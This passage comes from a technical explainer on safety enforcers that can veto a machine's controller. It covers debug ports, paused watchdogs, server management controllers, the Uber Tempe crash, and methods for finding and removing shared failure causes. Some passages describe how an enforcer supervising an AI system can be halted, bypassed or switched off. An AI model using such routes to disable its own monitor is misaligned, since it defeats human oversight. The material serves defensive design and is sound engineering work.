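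A convincing account of how the software could fail does not establish what happened in a particular crash. *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a 2013 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, notes that the trial evidence did not directly link the software defects to the accident. Investigators had established only the general order of events, and the court could not determine what had caused the long skid marks before the collision. The jury found against Toyota, and the parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

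The lack of direct evidence does not rule out a software fault either. NASA observed that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could record the software's state before an incident, so a stopped task might leave no trace. It is well established that both processors depended on pedal data from one chip, but nobody has shown that this shared path caused a crash. The malfunction Barr described was in the main processor's software, not in the converter.

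#### The brakes' hidden dependence

The driver could still override the throttle with the brakes, and NASA found no electrical fault in the throttle system that could disable the brakes. But the two systems were coupled through the engine's air intake. Suction from the intake powers the brake booster, which multiplies the force of the driver's foot by about five. A wide-open throttle reduces that suction, so a driver who pumps the brakes can use up the stored suction in two or three presses.

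Without this assistance, a Camry in the road safety regulator's tests still slowed adequately with 112 pounds of force on the pedal and the throttle up to 35 degrees open. With the throttle wide open, holding the car takes an average of 175 pounds, according to Koopman (2014), another of the plaintiffs' experts. A failure that opened the throttle could therefore make the brakes much harder to use when the driver needed them.

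## Diagnostic, debug and disable interfaces

Most of the couplings described so far are side effects of sharing a part, but engineers build diagnostic interfaces on purpose. These are ports or command sets for testing, repairing, reprogramming or disabling a component, and anyone who uses one can overrule the enforcer without breaking anything.

### Why maintainers need a way in

Suppose the corridor robot stops several times a day for no visible reason, and a technician connects a laptop to the debug port on the enforcer's circuit board. *Debug support (DBG)*, a chapter from a chip's reference manual, explains that a technician can use such a port to halt the processor at a chosen instruction, or whenever it uses a chosen piece of data, then examine its state and let it continue. On the robot, this would reveal which distance triggered the stop and which limit the enforcer applied. If the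 cause is a bug, the technician can often load a corrected program through the same port.

Loading a program may also affect the rest of the robot. If its components share a network, the service tool may make them suspend their routine messages, including the enforcer's permission, so that the new program arrives faster.

All these functions take precedence over the permission loop, because the loop is only a program. The enforcer can block a command from the planner but not a halt, because a halted processor executes no instructions. It may also be unable to protect its stored limits, because on many chips a debugger's reads and writes bypass the memory protection unit.

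If the technician halts the enforcer's processor, the renewals stop and the robot brakes within 150 milliseconds. Halting the motor drive's processor is more dangerous. If the drive counts down the permission in software, the halt also stops the countdown, but the motors may keep running because separate timer circuits often generate the pulses that control them.

STMicroelectronics' *STM32F405 Reference Manual* describes a setting that determines whether each timer keeps counting during a halt or stops and disables its outputs. One group of timers keeps counting by default. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could then travel 15 metres in 10 seconds while the enforcer refused permission to a drive that was no longer reading its messages. Technicians can avoid this by lifting the wheels off the floor before connecting the debugger. A better design puts the countdown in a circuit that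 keeps running when the drive's processor halts.

### Watchdogs that pause for the debugger

A halted processor can't refresh its watchdog, so the watchdog would reset it while the technician was still examining it, destroying much of the evidence. Chipmakers prevent this by letting the debugger pause the watchdog.

Microchip's *Cortex-M3 Processor in Debug State* explains that on one chip, the processor automatically sends the watchdog a "halted" signal, which stops the watchdog's counter so that no reset interrupts a debugging session. The STMicroelectronics STM32F405 has two watchdogs, and the engineer can set each one separately to stop or continue during a halt.

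Short timeouts make the conflict worse. Jäger reports in *samples*, a change to example code for the Zephyr operating system, that some boards could no longer be reprogrammed if the watchdog's timeout was under 100 milliseconds. The change makes the watchdog pause when a debugger halts the processor. *WDT resets the board during DEBUG*, a discussion on a chipmaker's support forum, advises not enabling the watchdog while debugging. That is convenient on a workbench, but it creates a second version of the software with no watchdog, which someone has to keep off working robots.

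On a chip with several processor cores, debugging one program can pause the watchdog that guards another. According to Microchip's *Watchdog Halt*, engineers can set either of a chip's two watchdogs to stop while a particular core is in its debug state. Suppose the planner runs on core 0 and the enforcer on core 1. If the enforcer's watchdog is set to stop when core 0 enters its debug state, an engineer who halts the planner also pauses that watchdog. The enforcer keeps running, but if it hangs during the session, nothing resets it.

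A watchdog can pause even when neither core has halted. Docs.rs' *Type Alias rp2040_pac::watchdog::ctrl::W*, programming documentation for the RP2040 chip, lists three separate conditions for a pause: the first processor is in debug mode, the second processor is in debug mode, or a debugger is using the chip's internal bus, the path to its memory and devices. If engineers enable the third, a tool that only reads data for a graph could pause the watchdog while the robot is driving.

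These documents establish that the pause exists and how it works, but not how often machines have operated with their watchdogs paused. That would normally require leaving a debugger attached. Permission that expires also limits the harm if the enforcer hangs.

A watchdog on a separate chip can avoid the problem. STMicroelectronics' *STM32C5 series safety manual* (2026) and *STM32F4 Series safety manual* (2023) both rely on an external watchdog to bring a single-chip system to its safe state when the software can't respond. Unless designers connect it to the debugger, an external watchdog responds to a halted processor as it would to a crashed one. It will also interrupt every debugging session, so technicians may want a jumper or switch that disables it. A forgotten jumper is worse than a paused counter because it keeps the watchdog disabled after the technician disconnects the debugger.

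The 2026 manual also assumes that users erase and reprogram the chip's memory only in a maintenance state, and never as part of a safety function. It makes the machine's manufacturer responsible for checking this assumption and assessing hazards from misuse and poor security. A robot builder who leaves the programming port active in normal operation can't rely on the chip's safety rating to cover the consequences.

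### Management controllers in servers

When the supervised machine is a computer system in a data centre, the enforcer may be a program on a server. Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes these controllers as trusted components that work separately from the server's operating system and firmware, even when the server is shut down. (Firmware is the built-in software that starts a computer and controls its hardware.)

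Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) have broad authority over servers because administrators need to repair them remotely, even after a failure. A server that has crashed can't restart itself, and one with damaged firmware may be unable to load a replacement. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) lists temperature and voltage readings, firmware upgrades and remote debugging among the controller's uses. An administrator can also use it to switch the server off and on again, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports that the controller's own firmware has access to all of the server's resources and runs outside the operating system's control.

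An enforcer that runs on the operating system can't block a command from the management controller, whatever privileges the enforcer has. If an administrator restarts the enforcer's server and it takes five minutes to return, a system that fails open runs unsupervised for those five minutes.

Putting the enforcer on its own server doesn't necessarily help, because one management system often controls both machines. Such systems let administrators handle large numbers of servers remotely (US National Security Agency, 2023). An administrator could disable the AI system and its enforcer together by sending a faulty firmware update to every server in a group, or restart the enforcer alone by choosing the wrong name from a list.

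Attackers can misuse the same authority, and the NSA warns that owners often overlook the necessary defences. The NSA and CISA recommend stronger passwords and settings, regular updates, monitoring of the controller's integrity and a separate virtual network for management traffic. Different administrator accounts for the AI system and its enforcer would also make sense, so that permission to maintain the system doesn't include permission to switch off the enforcer.

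### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both inactive.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why engaging Uber's automated driving system also turned off Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo had given Uber access to its driver assistance systems to allow "seamless automatic deactivation" whenever Uber's system took over. An operator engaged Uber's system by pulling up a red knob and pressing a silver button. Volvo's systems worked normally when a person was driving.

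Uber and Volvo regarded their systems as incompatible for two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing which system to follow if both sent braking commands.

Uber's system had its own emergency braking, but with a narrower purpose. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g (7 metres per second squared) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

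NTSB's full accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lets readers compare the recorded events with Volvo's later simulation of its own system. All times are measured back from the actual impact.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system (recorded) | Volvo's system (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | |
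| 2.5 | Predicts a bicycle travelling along the next lane | Warns the driver |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | |
| 1.4 | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and holds back braking | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel | |

Uber's system held back braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

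The NTSB judged that the probable cause was not the disabled braking but the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators. The board separately found that turning off Volvo's systems without replacing their full capabilities had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk of testing on public roads. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, who had to catch the automated system's mistakes alone.

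#### What active braking might have done

Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, varying her walking speed and crossing angle. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in the result, but outside tests were consistent with it. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. At the speed of the Tempe car, the XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before impact. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, tested a different Volvo with the same generation of equipment. That car avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph.

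The simulated results are somewhat better than the system's stated limits suggest. Its pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling at 43.8 mph at 1.5 seconds before impact, and a 28 mph reduction would have left it moving at nearly 16 mph.

A larger reservation is that neither test included Uber's eight radars, whose signals were one reason Uber turned off Volvo's braking. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Thatcham used a standard car. The results are good evidence about a standard Volvo on that road, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Uber had left Volvo's braking on in March 2018.

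#### What Uber and Volvo changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, with Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking active at all times. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency, at which they still worked effectively. The two companies had also agreed which system takes priority in which circumstances when both command the brakes. Uber's system no longer held back emergency braking and would brake hard even if this could only soften an impact.

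Uber reported no increase in false alarms after that last change, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, which is much easier than driving on a 45 mph road at night.

#### How far Tempe is an example of hidden coupling

Uber deliberately designed its car to disable Volvo's braking system, using means that Volvo provided. No component failed, and radar interference played no part in the crash because the braking system it might have misled was inactive.

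The couplings disabled the veto indirectly. A block diagram would have shown two braking systems with separate sensors and software, but they shared a band of radio frequencies and a brake module. This made the two systems difficult to run together, so the engineers turned off the one they weren't testing. An engineer searching for dependent failures might have marked the radar problem as solved, since an inactive system can't misread a signal.

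The changes after the crash show that the conflict could be resolved technically while keeping both systems. They don't show how difficult resolving it was, because Uber was also revising its software, training and management during those nine months.

Volvo's braking was also easy to remove because it failed open. It acted only when it predicted a collision, and the car could drive without it. If the brake module had released the brakes only while Volvo's system kept sending a permission signal, deactivating that system would have kept the car parked. Uber would then have had to resolve the conflict or build a replacement before the first test drive.

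Uber's caution about unnecessary braking was understandable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures don't show that needless braking caused any of the collisions, but every time a car brakes at speed for a false alarm, it risks being hit from behind. Always applying the harder braking command would be simple and would preserve the veto, but it would cause more false stops.

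### Controls on ports and bypasses

The corridor robot's builder can permanently disable the debug port when the robot leaves the factory. This is the simplest protection, but it prevents engineers from examining a robot that behaves strangely in service. Alternatively, the builder can make the port require authentication. The chip sends the service tool a random number and opens the port only if the tool uses a secret key to calculate the correct reply. The number changes each time, so a recorded reply won't work later.

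Authenticating the person using the port does not ensure that the robot is safe to run afterwards. Uber, for example, had authorised access to the Volvo systems. The builder therefore also needs controls that apply to authorised users.

A key switch on the robot could separate service from operation. In the operating state, the debug port ignores commands to halt the processor or change its memory. In the service state, the port works but a relay disconnects the motors, so the robot can't drive while its enforcer is halted. The switch has to control the relay directly, because the technician might have paused the program that would otherwise block motion.

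Some faults appear only when the robot is moving. To diagnose them, the builder could allow slow movement while the technician holds down a button that stops the robot when released. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot moves 12.5 centimetres if the technician takes half a second to let go. During such a test the technician is doing the enforcer's job, which is reasonable for a few minutes in an empty area but, as the Tempe operator's inattention suggests, not for a whole shift.

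#### Bypasses that expire

Technicians sometimes need to bypass the enforcer so that the drive runs without its permission, for example to test a motor while the enforcer's board is out for repair. They may then forget to cancel the bypass. Suppose they service the robot once a month and leave the bypass on after one visit in 100. If they always discover it at the next visit, the enforcer has no effect 1% of the time on average. That is about 40 times the probability of failure calculated earlier for two relays with a β of 5%, so forgetting to cancel a bypass can matter far more than the quality of the relays.

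Now suppose the bypass cancels itself after two hours. With about 730 hours in a month, the average falls to

0.01 × 2/730 = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

A bypass that expires on a timer works only if the timer keeps running. A timer in the drive's processor may stop when a debugger halts the processor, so the bypass needs a separate timer with its own clock. While the bypass is active, a flashing light on the robot should warn people nearby, and a message to the control room should warn anyone who might send the robot on a job.

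An expiry time wouldn't have helped in Tempe, because the deactivation was a permanent part of the design. Before anyone approves a permanent bypass, engineers should list what the existing safeguard can do and show that another safeguard does each of those things at least as well. The NTSB found that some of the collision-avoidance abilities of Uber's system were below those of the system it replaced, so it would have failed this comparison.

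#### Checks before restart

Before the robot returns to work, the technician needs evidence that the enforcer is active and that its refusals still stop the wheels. A suitable procedure has four steps.

1. Unplug the debugger, then disconnect the robot's power completely and restore it. An ordinary reset may not be enough. On the STM32F405, the debug settings for one group of timers survive a reset and return to their defaults only when the chip powers up again.
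2. Compare the enforcer's installed program and stored limits with the approved versions.
3. Confirm that the drive receives several renewals in a row, each on time.
4. With the robot moving slowly, place a test obstacle in front of the lidar and confirm that the drive cuts the current.

The fourth step takes the most effort, and a hurried technician is most likely to skip it. A test program that renews permission every 100 milliseconds, whatever the lidar detects, would pass the third step. The second step should catch that program, but it would miss a drive that still had its bypass on, because the enforcer's own program would be correct. The fourth step would reveal either fault, because the robot would keep moving towards the test obstacle.

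## How hidden couplings are found

An obstacle test after a service visit shows that the enforcer can stop the robot that day, but not whether it could do so during a power surge or a flood of network traffic. Engineers look for hidden couplings first in the design documents, then on the finished machine, where they also create faults on purpose.

### Dependent failure analysis

Part 9 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets the requirements for dependent failure analysis, the systematic search for shared causes of failure. Part 11 adds guidance and examples for chips. Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko, of the chip-design company Synopsys, recommend that engineers work back from the accident to its possible causes and also forward from known causes, such as a failing clock, to their effects. Working forward can reveal failures that nobody considered when working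 back.

On the corridor robot, the analysis has five steps.

1. State the independence claim. For example, no single failure may both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the enforcer from cutting the motor current within 200 milliseconds. That limit is the 150 milliseconds for which a permission lasts, plus 50 for processing. Nobody can test a claim that merely calls the enforcer "independent".
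2. List every resource that each side uses, and whatever those resources depend on in turn. At Forsmark, the missed dependence was in the power supply of a speed sensor.
3. Trace what one failure of each resource does to both sides.
4. Choose a measure, which either prevents the failure from spreading or detects it and responds. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), from the German electrical industry association, accepts detection only if the system's reduced behaviour afterwards is still safe.
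5. Verify that the measure works. If too much risk remains, improve the measure and check again.

An earlier ISO guide for chips (2016), since withdrawn, divides the work into twelve steps. At two points, engineers have to check whether they have enough information to judge a cause or a measure. These checks are easy to skip because a table cell may be empty either because the two sides share nothing or because nobody has found out whether they do.

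Checklists of causes help with the second step. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, from an open-source project for car software, groups causes into shared resources, communication, shared inputs and unintended impact. On the robot, the lidar is a shared input, and a camera that overwrites the enforcer's stopping distance is an unintended impact. A fifth group covers development, because two programs written by the same people with the same tools may contain the same mistake. The checklist is for software, so it includes the operating system and processor time but not the power supply, ground or clock. Hardware engineers have to add those, along with heat, water and vibration. The checklist also rates every entry "medium" in importance, so the ratings don't help engineers decide where to start.

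### The robot's shared resources

Suppose the builder makes a cheap version of the robot in which the planner and the enforcer share as many resources as possible. The table lists one failure for each shared resource, although a full analysis would list several.

| Shared resource | One failure | Does the robot stop in time? | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply: one 3.3 V rail | A surge in the planner's current resets the enforcer | Yes, the permission expires | Separate regulators |
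| Ground: one return wire | The planner's current makes an obstacle seem 0.5 metres further away | No | Separate return for the distance sensor |
| Clock: one oscillator for the enforcer and the drive | The clock stops, and so does the drive's countdown | No | An oscillator for the drive alone |
| Reset: one wire to both processors and the drive | The planner's watchdog resets all three | Only if the drive's outputs switch off during the reset | A resistor that holds the outputs off |
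| Interrupts: one core for network traffic and the enforcer | A faulty network device delays the enforcer's checks | Yes, once a renewal is late | A limit on interrupts |
| Memory: one chip | A camera frame overwrites the stopping distance | No | An IOMMU |
| Sensors: one lidar | The lidar measures the wall behind a glass door | No | A second sensor of another type |
| Actuator: one motor drive | A fault makes the drive ignore the expiry | No | A separate relay in the motor's power line |
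| Service port: one port for every processor | A technician halts the drive's processor | No | A relay that disconnects the motors during service |

In six of the nine rows, the robot keeps moving after its permission should have expired. The builder should deal with those first. The supply and interrupt failures, as listed here, mostly cause nuisance stops.

The reset failure comes from a coupling that the software diagram doesn't show. On that diagram, the planner sends speed commands to the drive and the enforcer sends permissions, with no arrow between the planner and the enforcer. The circuit diagram shows a wire from the planner's watchdog to the reset pins of both processors and the drive. If the planner hangs, its watchdog also restarts the enforcer. If the restart takes 0.2 seconds and the drive's output pins drift to a level that keeps the motors on, a robot moving at its top speed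 of 3 metres per second travels 60 centimetres with no enforcer and no countdown. A resistor costing almost nothing can hold those pins at the "off" level.

*Evaluating Component Reliability in Safety Applications through Failure Analysis*, a master's thesis by Krishnamurthy and Venkata Ramanan (2023), uses a real example supplied by Volvo Cars. Two power supplies feed one zone controller, a computer that distributes power and manages other electronics in part of a car. The supplies meet at the controller, so current can flow backwards from a working supply into a failed one unless a component blocks it. This path is easy to miss on a block diagram, where the second supply looks like a simple backup.

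In their thesis, Krishnamurthy and Venkata Ramanan compared two blocking circuits. They calculated that the one built around a part not developed to ISO 26262 was less reliable against latent faults, which stay unnoticed until something else fails. For example, a blocking transistor that is stuck on still carries current normally, so the fault has no effect until one of the supplies short-circuits. They left practical tests to later work.

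### Common causes in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose the robot hits an obstacle only if the planner makes a dangerous error and the veto fails. Let P be an error in the planner itself, E a failure of the enforcer itself, and S a lidar fault that gives both of them the same false distance. S belongs under both branches of the tree, which simplifies as follows:

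(P or S) and (E or S) = S or (P and E)

The lidar fault can therefore cause the accident alone, although the tree has an AND gate at the top. Suppose that in an hour of driving the probability of P is 1 in 100, of E 1 in 1,000 and of S 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two branches as if they were independent gives

0.0101 × 0.0011 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The correct result is about

0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

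which is ten times as high.

The tree gives the correct result only if the shared event has the same name in both branches. If one engineer writes "lidar fault" and another writes "distance sensor error", a program that evaluates the tree will count them as two independent events. *ALFRED* (2021) describes a method that does not rely on engineers' memories. Engineers record which hardware each software function needs, and the method adds that hardware's failures to every function that depends on it. If the planner and the enforcer both need one memory chip, the chip's failures automatically appear under both.

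*Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) searches for duplicate events in the fault tree of a nuclear plant's monitoring system. It found 28 software failures that could affect both systems in a redundant pair. Three of them involved software that controls the reference power for a set of temperature sensors. The sensors' signals were physically isolated, so an engineer who checked only the signal wires would have missed that all the readings depended on that power. Some errors in this software could cause misleading outputs on four of the five calculators and alarms.

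### Interference between processor cores

The planner and the enforcer may run on different cores of one chip. Aviation has guidance for this arrangement in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), and in the US FAA's very similar *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Each describes an acceptable way to comply with the rules, but not the only one. Both cover chips where the chip itself, or at least one program on it, falls under one of the three strictest of aviation's five levels of development rigour.

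EASA uses the term interference channel for any property of the chip and its system software that may let one program disturb another. A shared cache is an example. Such a channel can exist even if the two programs never exchange data, so a data-flow diagram won't show it.

If the robot's builder followed the guidance, the main tasks would be these:

- Record the chip's settings, including which cores are active, how fast they run and whether energy-saving functions can slow them down or switch them off. EASA notes that this may be undesirable on cores that run safety-critical software.
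- Identify the interference channels and verify the protection against each one. A channel needs no protection if it can't affect the software in the final configuration.
- Verify that the chip can meet the total demand for memory and other shared resources in the worst case, with all the software running.
- Measure whether each program finishes on time.

How the builder does the last task depends on whether the chip has robust partitioning, which prevents a program from overwriting another's storage or using more than its share of time and other resources. If the builder has verified robust partitioning, they can test the enforcer's timing alone. Otherwise, they must test it with all the other software running, unless they have shown that the enforcer is protected against interference. With heavy memory traffic, as in the earlier example, testing the enforcer alone would be badly misleading.

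EASA prefers tests on the real chip to simulation, because interference happens through proprietary mechanisms that a simulation is less likely to reproduce accurately. At the two strictest levels, the developer must also provide a way to handle failures within the chip, possibly with a "safety net" independent of it. On the robot, the safety net could be an external circuit that has its own clock and cuts the motor current.

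The guidance assumes that each program stays on the core where it started, which many ordinary operating systems don't guarantee. The FAA also excludes cores that run several streams of instructions at once, because neither the industry nor the authorities have enough experience with them. For a robot with a neural network, the reference to a final configuration may be the hardest part to satisfy. If the builder installs a larger network, the memory traffic changes, and the old timing tests no longer cover the robot that customers use.

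### Inspection by physical location

Circuit diagrams show what connects to what, but usually not which parts are next to each other. Aircraft engineers address this with zonal safety analysis. They divide the aircraft into zones and consider what could damage all the parts in each zone, whatever system they belong to. The robot's builder can do the same with the battery compartment, the electronics box, the sensor mast and the wheel housings.

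Suppose the robot has two relays in the motor's power line, each with its own control wire. The circuit diagram shows the wires as separate, but an installer has run both through one clamp beside a 24-volt cable. If vibration wears through the insulation, the cable could touch both wires and hold both relays closed. An inspector who followed only one relay's wire might miss the problem, but checking everything in the clamp reveals it. The installer can then move one wire to the other side of the frame.

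Heat can also disable parts that have no electrical connection to each other. If the enforcer's board is directly above the motor drive, a long climb with a heavy load may overheat both. The inspector should measure the board's temperature after such a climb, since it may be cool when the robot is standing in the workshop.

To check for water risks, the inspector looks for the lowest parts of the machine and the routes by which liquid could reach them. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the 2011 tsunami flooded emergency generators and switchboards in basements. On the robot, a leaking load could flood a box that contains both the enforcer and its backup relay, and separate power supplies would not protect them.

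The inspector has to look at a finished robot, because drawings rarely record every cable clamp and bend. The result applies only to robots assembled in the same way. A technician who replaces a cable may take a shorter route, so the inspector has to repeat the inspection after major repairs.

### Fault-injection tests

In a fault-injection test, engineers create a fault and check whether the machine still stops in time. For the robot, they can raise the wheels off the floor and simulate an obstacle while varying one condition.

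- **Supply.** They lower the voltage in small steps, then apply brief dips. ISO's 2016 guide also lists regulator faults such as slow drift, oscillation within the permitted range and a wrong start-up time. A test that only lowers the voltage would miss all of these.
- **Clock.** They stop the clock, then run it too slowly. A stopped clock shows whether the drive's countdown is separate, while a slow one may reveal that a permission lasts too long.
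- **Processor and memory.** They run the planner's largest neural network with every camera on while they increase the network traffic.
- **Service session.** They connect the service tool and halt each processor in turn.

A separate instrument should measure the motor current, because the robot's own log depends on the clock and processors under test. The longest delay matters more than the average. If 99 runs stop in 150 milliseconds and one takes 900, the average is 157.5 milliseconds, which is within the 200-millisecond limit. A robot at top speed would have travelled 2.7 metres during the slow run.

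Engineers can also break the software on purpose. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025) pairs such faults with the protection that should respond. For example, if important tasks never get to run, the watchdog should act. If the operating system runs out of memory for its message queues, the program should detect this from the error codes it receives. Changes of state also need tests. *Early Detection of Functional Corner Case Bugs* lists resets and switching power or clocks on and off among the causes of failure that chip engineers should check.

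#### A published example

In *ISO 26262 Dependent Failure Analysis using PSS*, Jang, Kim and colleagues describe automated tests of a simulated Samsung chip. They injected faults into memory that several processor cores shared. These faults included errors that error correction could not repair and invalid entries in the table that cores use to locate data. In one scenario, 85% of the actions were normal memory operations and 15% injected faults. Meanwhile, the test program changed the clock speed, switched cores off and on, and locked parts of memory.

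These disturbances can turn a recoverable fault into a lasting one. If a fault occurs while one core has locked an area of memory, other cores may wait indefinitely for that core to release it. Recovery can also require a reply from every memory management unit, and a unit in reset may not send one. For each combination, the program recorded how long recovery took and which disturbances were active. Engineers could then see which disturbance delayed recovery most and any cases where the chip never recovered.

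Jang and colleagues report generating hundreds of different conditions but give no total number of faults, detection rate or number of misses. Their paper therefore shows how to create awkward combinations, but not how reliably the method finds couplings. Some of them work for Cadence, which sells the test software. The tests ran in simulation, which has the weakness that EASA describes but lets engineers corrupt a chosen piece of data at a chosen moment.

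Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. Suppose the robot's builder injects 300 faults and the robot stops in time after every one. If it really failed to stop after 1% of such faults, the builder would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If only 30 of the 300 were clock faults, the result would be much weaker evidence about clocks. Even if 10% of clock faults caused a failure, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 tests. These calculations also assume that the injected faults are a random sample of those that occur in service. Engineers usually inject the faults they have thought of, so a good result may make the robot look safer than it is.

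### What each method can miss

Dependent failure analysis can find a rare coupling before anyone builds the robot, but only if someone lists the resource involved. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, examined six methods of listing software faults and their effects. They found no sound technical basis for requiring the nuclear industry to use any of them. Such lists can still be useful, but completing one doesn't prove a system is safe.

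Chip suppliers can make the list harder to complete. A data sheet may show two clocks without revealing whether they depend on the same voltage reference. Chonnad and colleagues recommend that suppliers share the possible causes of dependent failures with their customers. The supplier's safety manual should also state any protection that the customer must add outside the chip. This information gives the robot's builder useful conclusions, but not necessarily the chip layout needed to check them. If the supplier won't say whether two parts of a chip are separate, the cautious choice is to record them as shared.

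Tests on the real robot can reveal a coupling that appears in no document, including one inside a chip. But they show only the couplings that engineers happen to provoke, and nobody can test every combination. Suppose each of the nine resources in the table has five test settings. That gives

5⁹ = 1,953,125

combinations, which would take 3.7 years of continuous testing at one minute each. Testing the resources two at a time requires 36 pairs with 25 settings each, or 900 tests, which takes 15 hours. It would miss a coupling that appears only when the battery is low, the board is hot and the planner is busy.

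Engineers can use the analysis to choose combinations like that one for extra tests. If the circuit diagram shows that the battery, the planner and the enforcer's regulator affect the same voltage, engineers can test all three together and skip thousands of less plausible combinations. Inspection also identifies combinations to test, such as running the planner at full load while the drive below it is hot.

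The builder should also use test results to revise the analysis. If the robot stops late and no row of the table explains why, the builder has probably missed a shared resource. Extending the time limit until the test passes would leave that coupling in place.

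## How couplings are removed, and what separation leaves

The builder of the corridor robot can deal with a coupling by protecting the shared part, for example by adding an IOMMU to shared memory, or by moving the enforcer somewhere that doesn't use that part. Moving the enforcer often removes several couplings at once, including some that nobody has found. But it costs more, and the planner and the enforcer will always share at least the wheels.

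### Four degrees of separation

In this table, "also" means in addition to the couplings removed in the rows above.

| Where the enforcer runs | Couplings this removes | Couplings that remain | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software partition on the planner's processor | Stray writes by the planner; a planner that uses up all the processor time | Supply, clock, reset, memory traffic, hypervisor, sensors, motor drive | Setting up and verifying the hypervisor |
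| A safety island on the same chip | Also competition for processor cores and, if the island has its own memory and clock, most delays | Supply, heat, chip-wide settings, sensors, motor drive | Chip area; reliance on the chipmaker's account of the layout |
| A separate chip on the same board | Also faults inside the planner's chip; a shared debug port | Board supply and ground, heat, water, sensors, motor drive | Another part; slower and less detailed monitoring |
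| A separate unit with its own supply, sensors and relay | Also the shared board, supply and sensor | Design errors, location, maintenance, brakes | More parts and cables; more false stops |

A partition is the cheapest option because it needs no new hardware. On the 2025 rover, Nesti and colleagues strengthened theirs with a hypervisor that monitors security at runtime and checks that programs execute their instructions in the intended order. These protections are still software on the shared chip. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, point out that the cores on most commercial multicore chips share too much hardware for strong isolation. For example, a fault in the core with the highest privileges may disrupt the power and clock settings of the whole chip. They conclude that full isolation requires two separate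 boards.

A safety island is a part of a chip, or a companion chip, reserved for safety functions. Abella and colleagues have it run safety programs such as the enforcer and supervise the main processors, for instance by acting as their watchdog, starting their self-tests or measuring their use of shared memory. One series of Intel's Atom processors has an island that monitors faults and temperature and tests itself. NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin, a computer for cars, has a safety-rated microcontroller for a similar purpose.

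A separate chip on the robot's board can have its own oscillator, reset wire, memory and debug port. The board's designer can undo much of this separation with a single connection, such as one that lets the planner's watchdog reset both chips.

A separate unit could remove all nine shared resources in the cheap version of the robot. It would need its own battery and regulator, a distance sensor of another type and a relay in the motor's power line. Forsmark's four trains were largely separated from one another in this way, but the same surge still reached all of them.

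### System-Level Simplex

For System-Level Simplex, Bak and colleagues put the safety controller and decision module on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Because the safety logic is a circuit, it has no operating system that can crash and no other program to wait for. Their design process automatically built and checked a description of the system's architecture, then generated the hardware code.

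The design was applied to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. On the pendulum, it withstood faults injected into the controller software and the operating system. For the pacemaker, its safety guarantees were compared with those of an earlier generation. The design is also meant to cover faults in the main microprocessor, but the software fault tests are only indirect evidence that it does.

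Decision logic can still be wrong after it is moved into hardware. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) therefore used model checking in an industrial case study. In model checking, a program searches a design's reachable states for any that break a rule.

In a later prototype, Mohan and colleagues ran the complex controller on an ordinary quad-core computer, which calculated a motor command 50 times a second and wrote it to memory on the FPGA. The decision module then chose between this command and the safety controller's. The two sides still shared this memory, but the computer had no other path to the motor, so its software could neither disable the decision module nor bypass it. Timers on the FPGA also switched control to the safety controller if the computer's control task ran for too long or too short a time.

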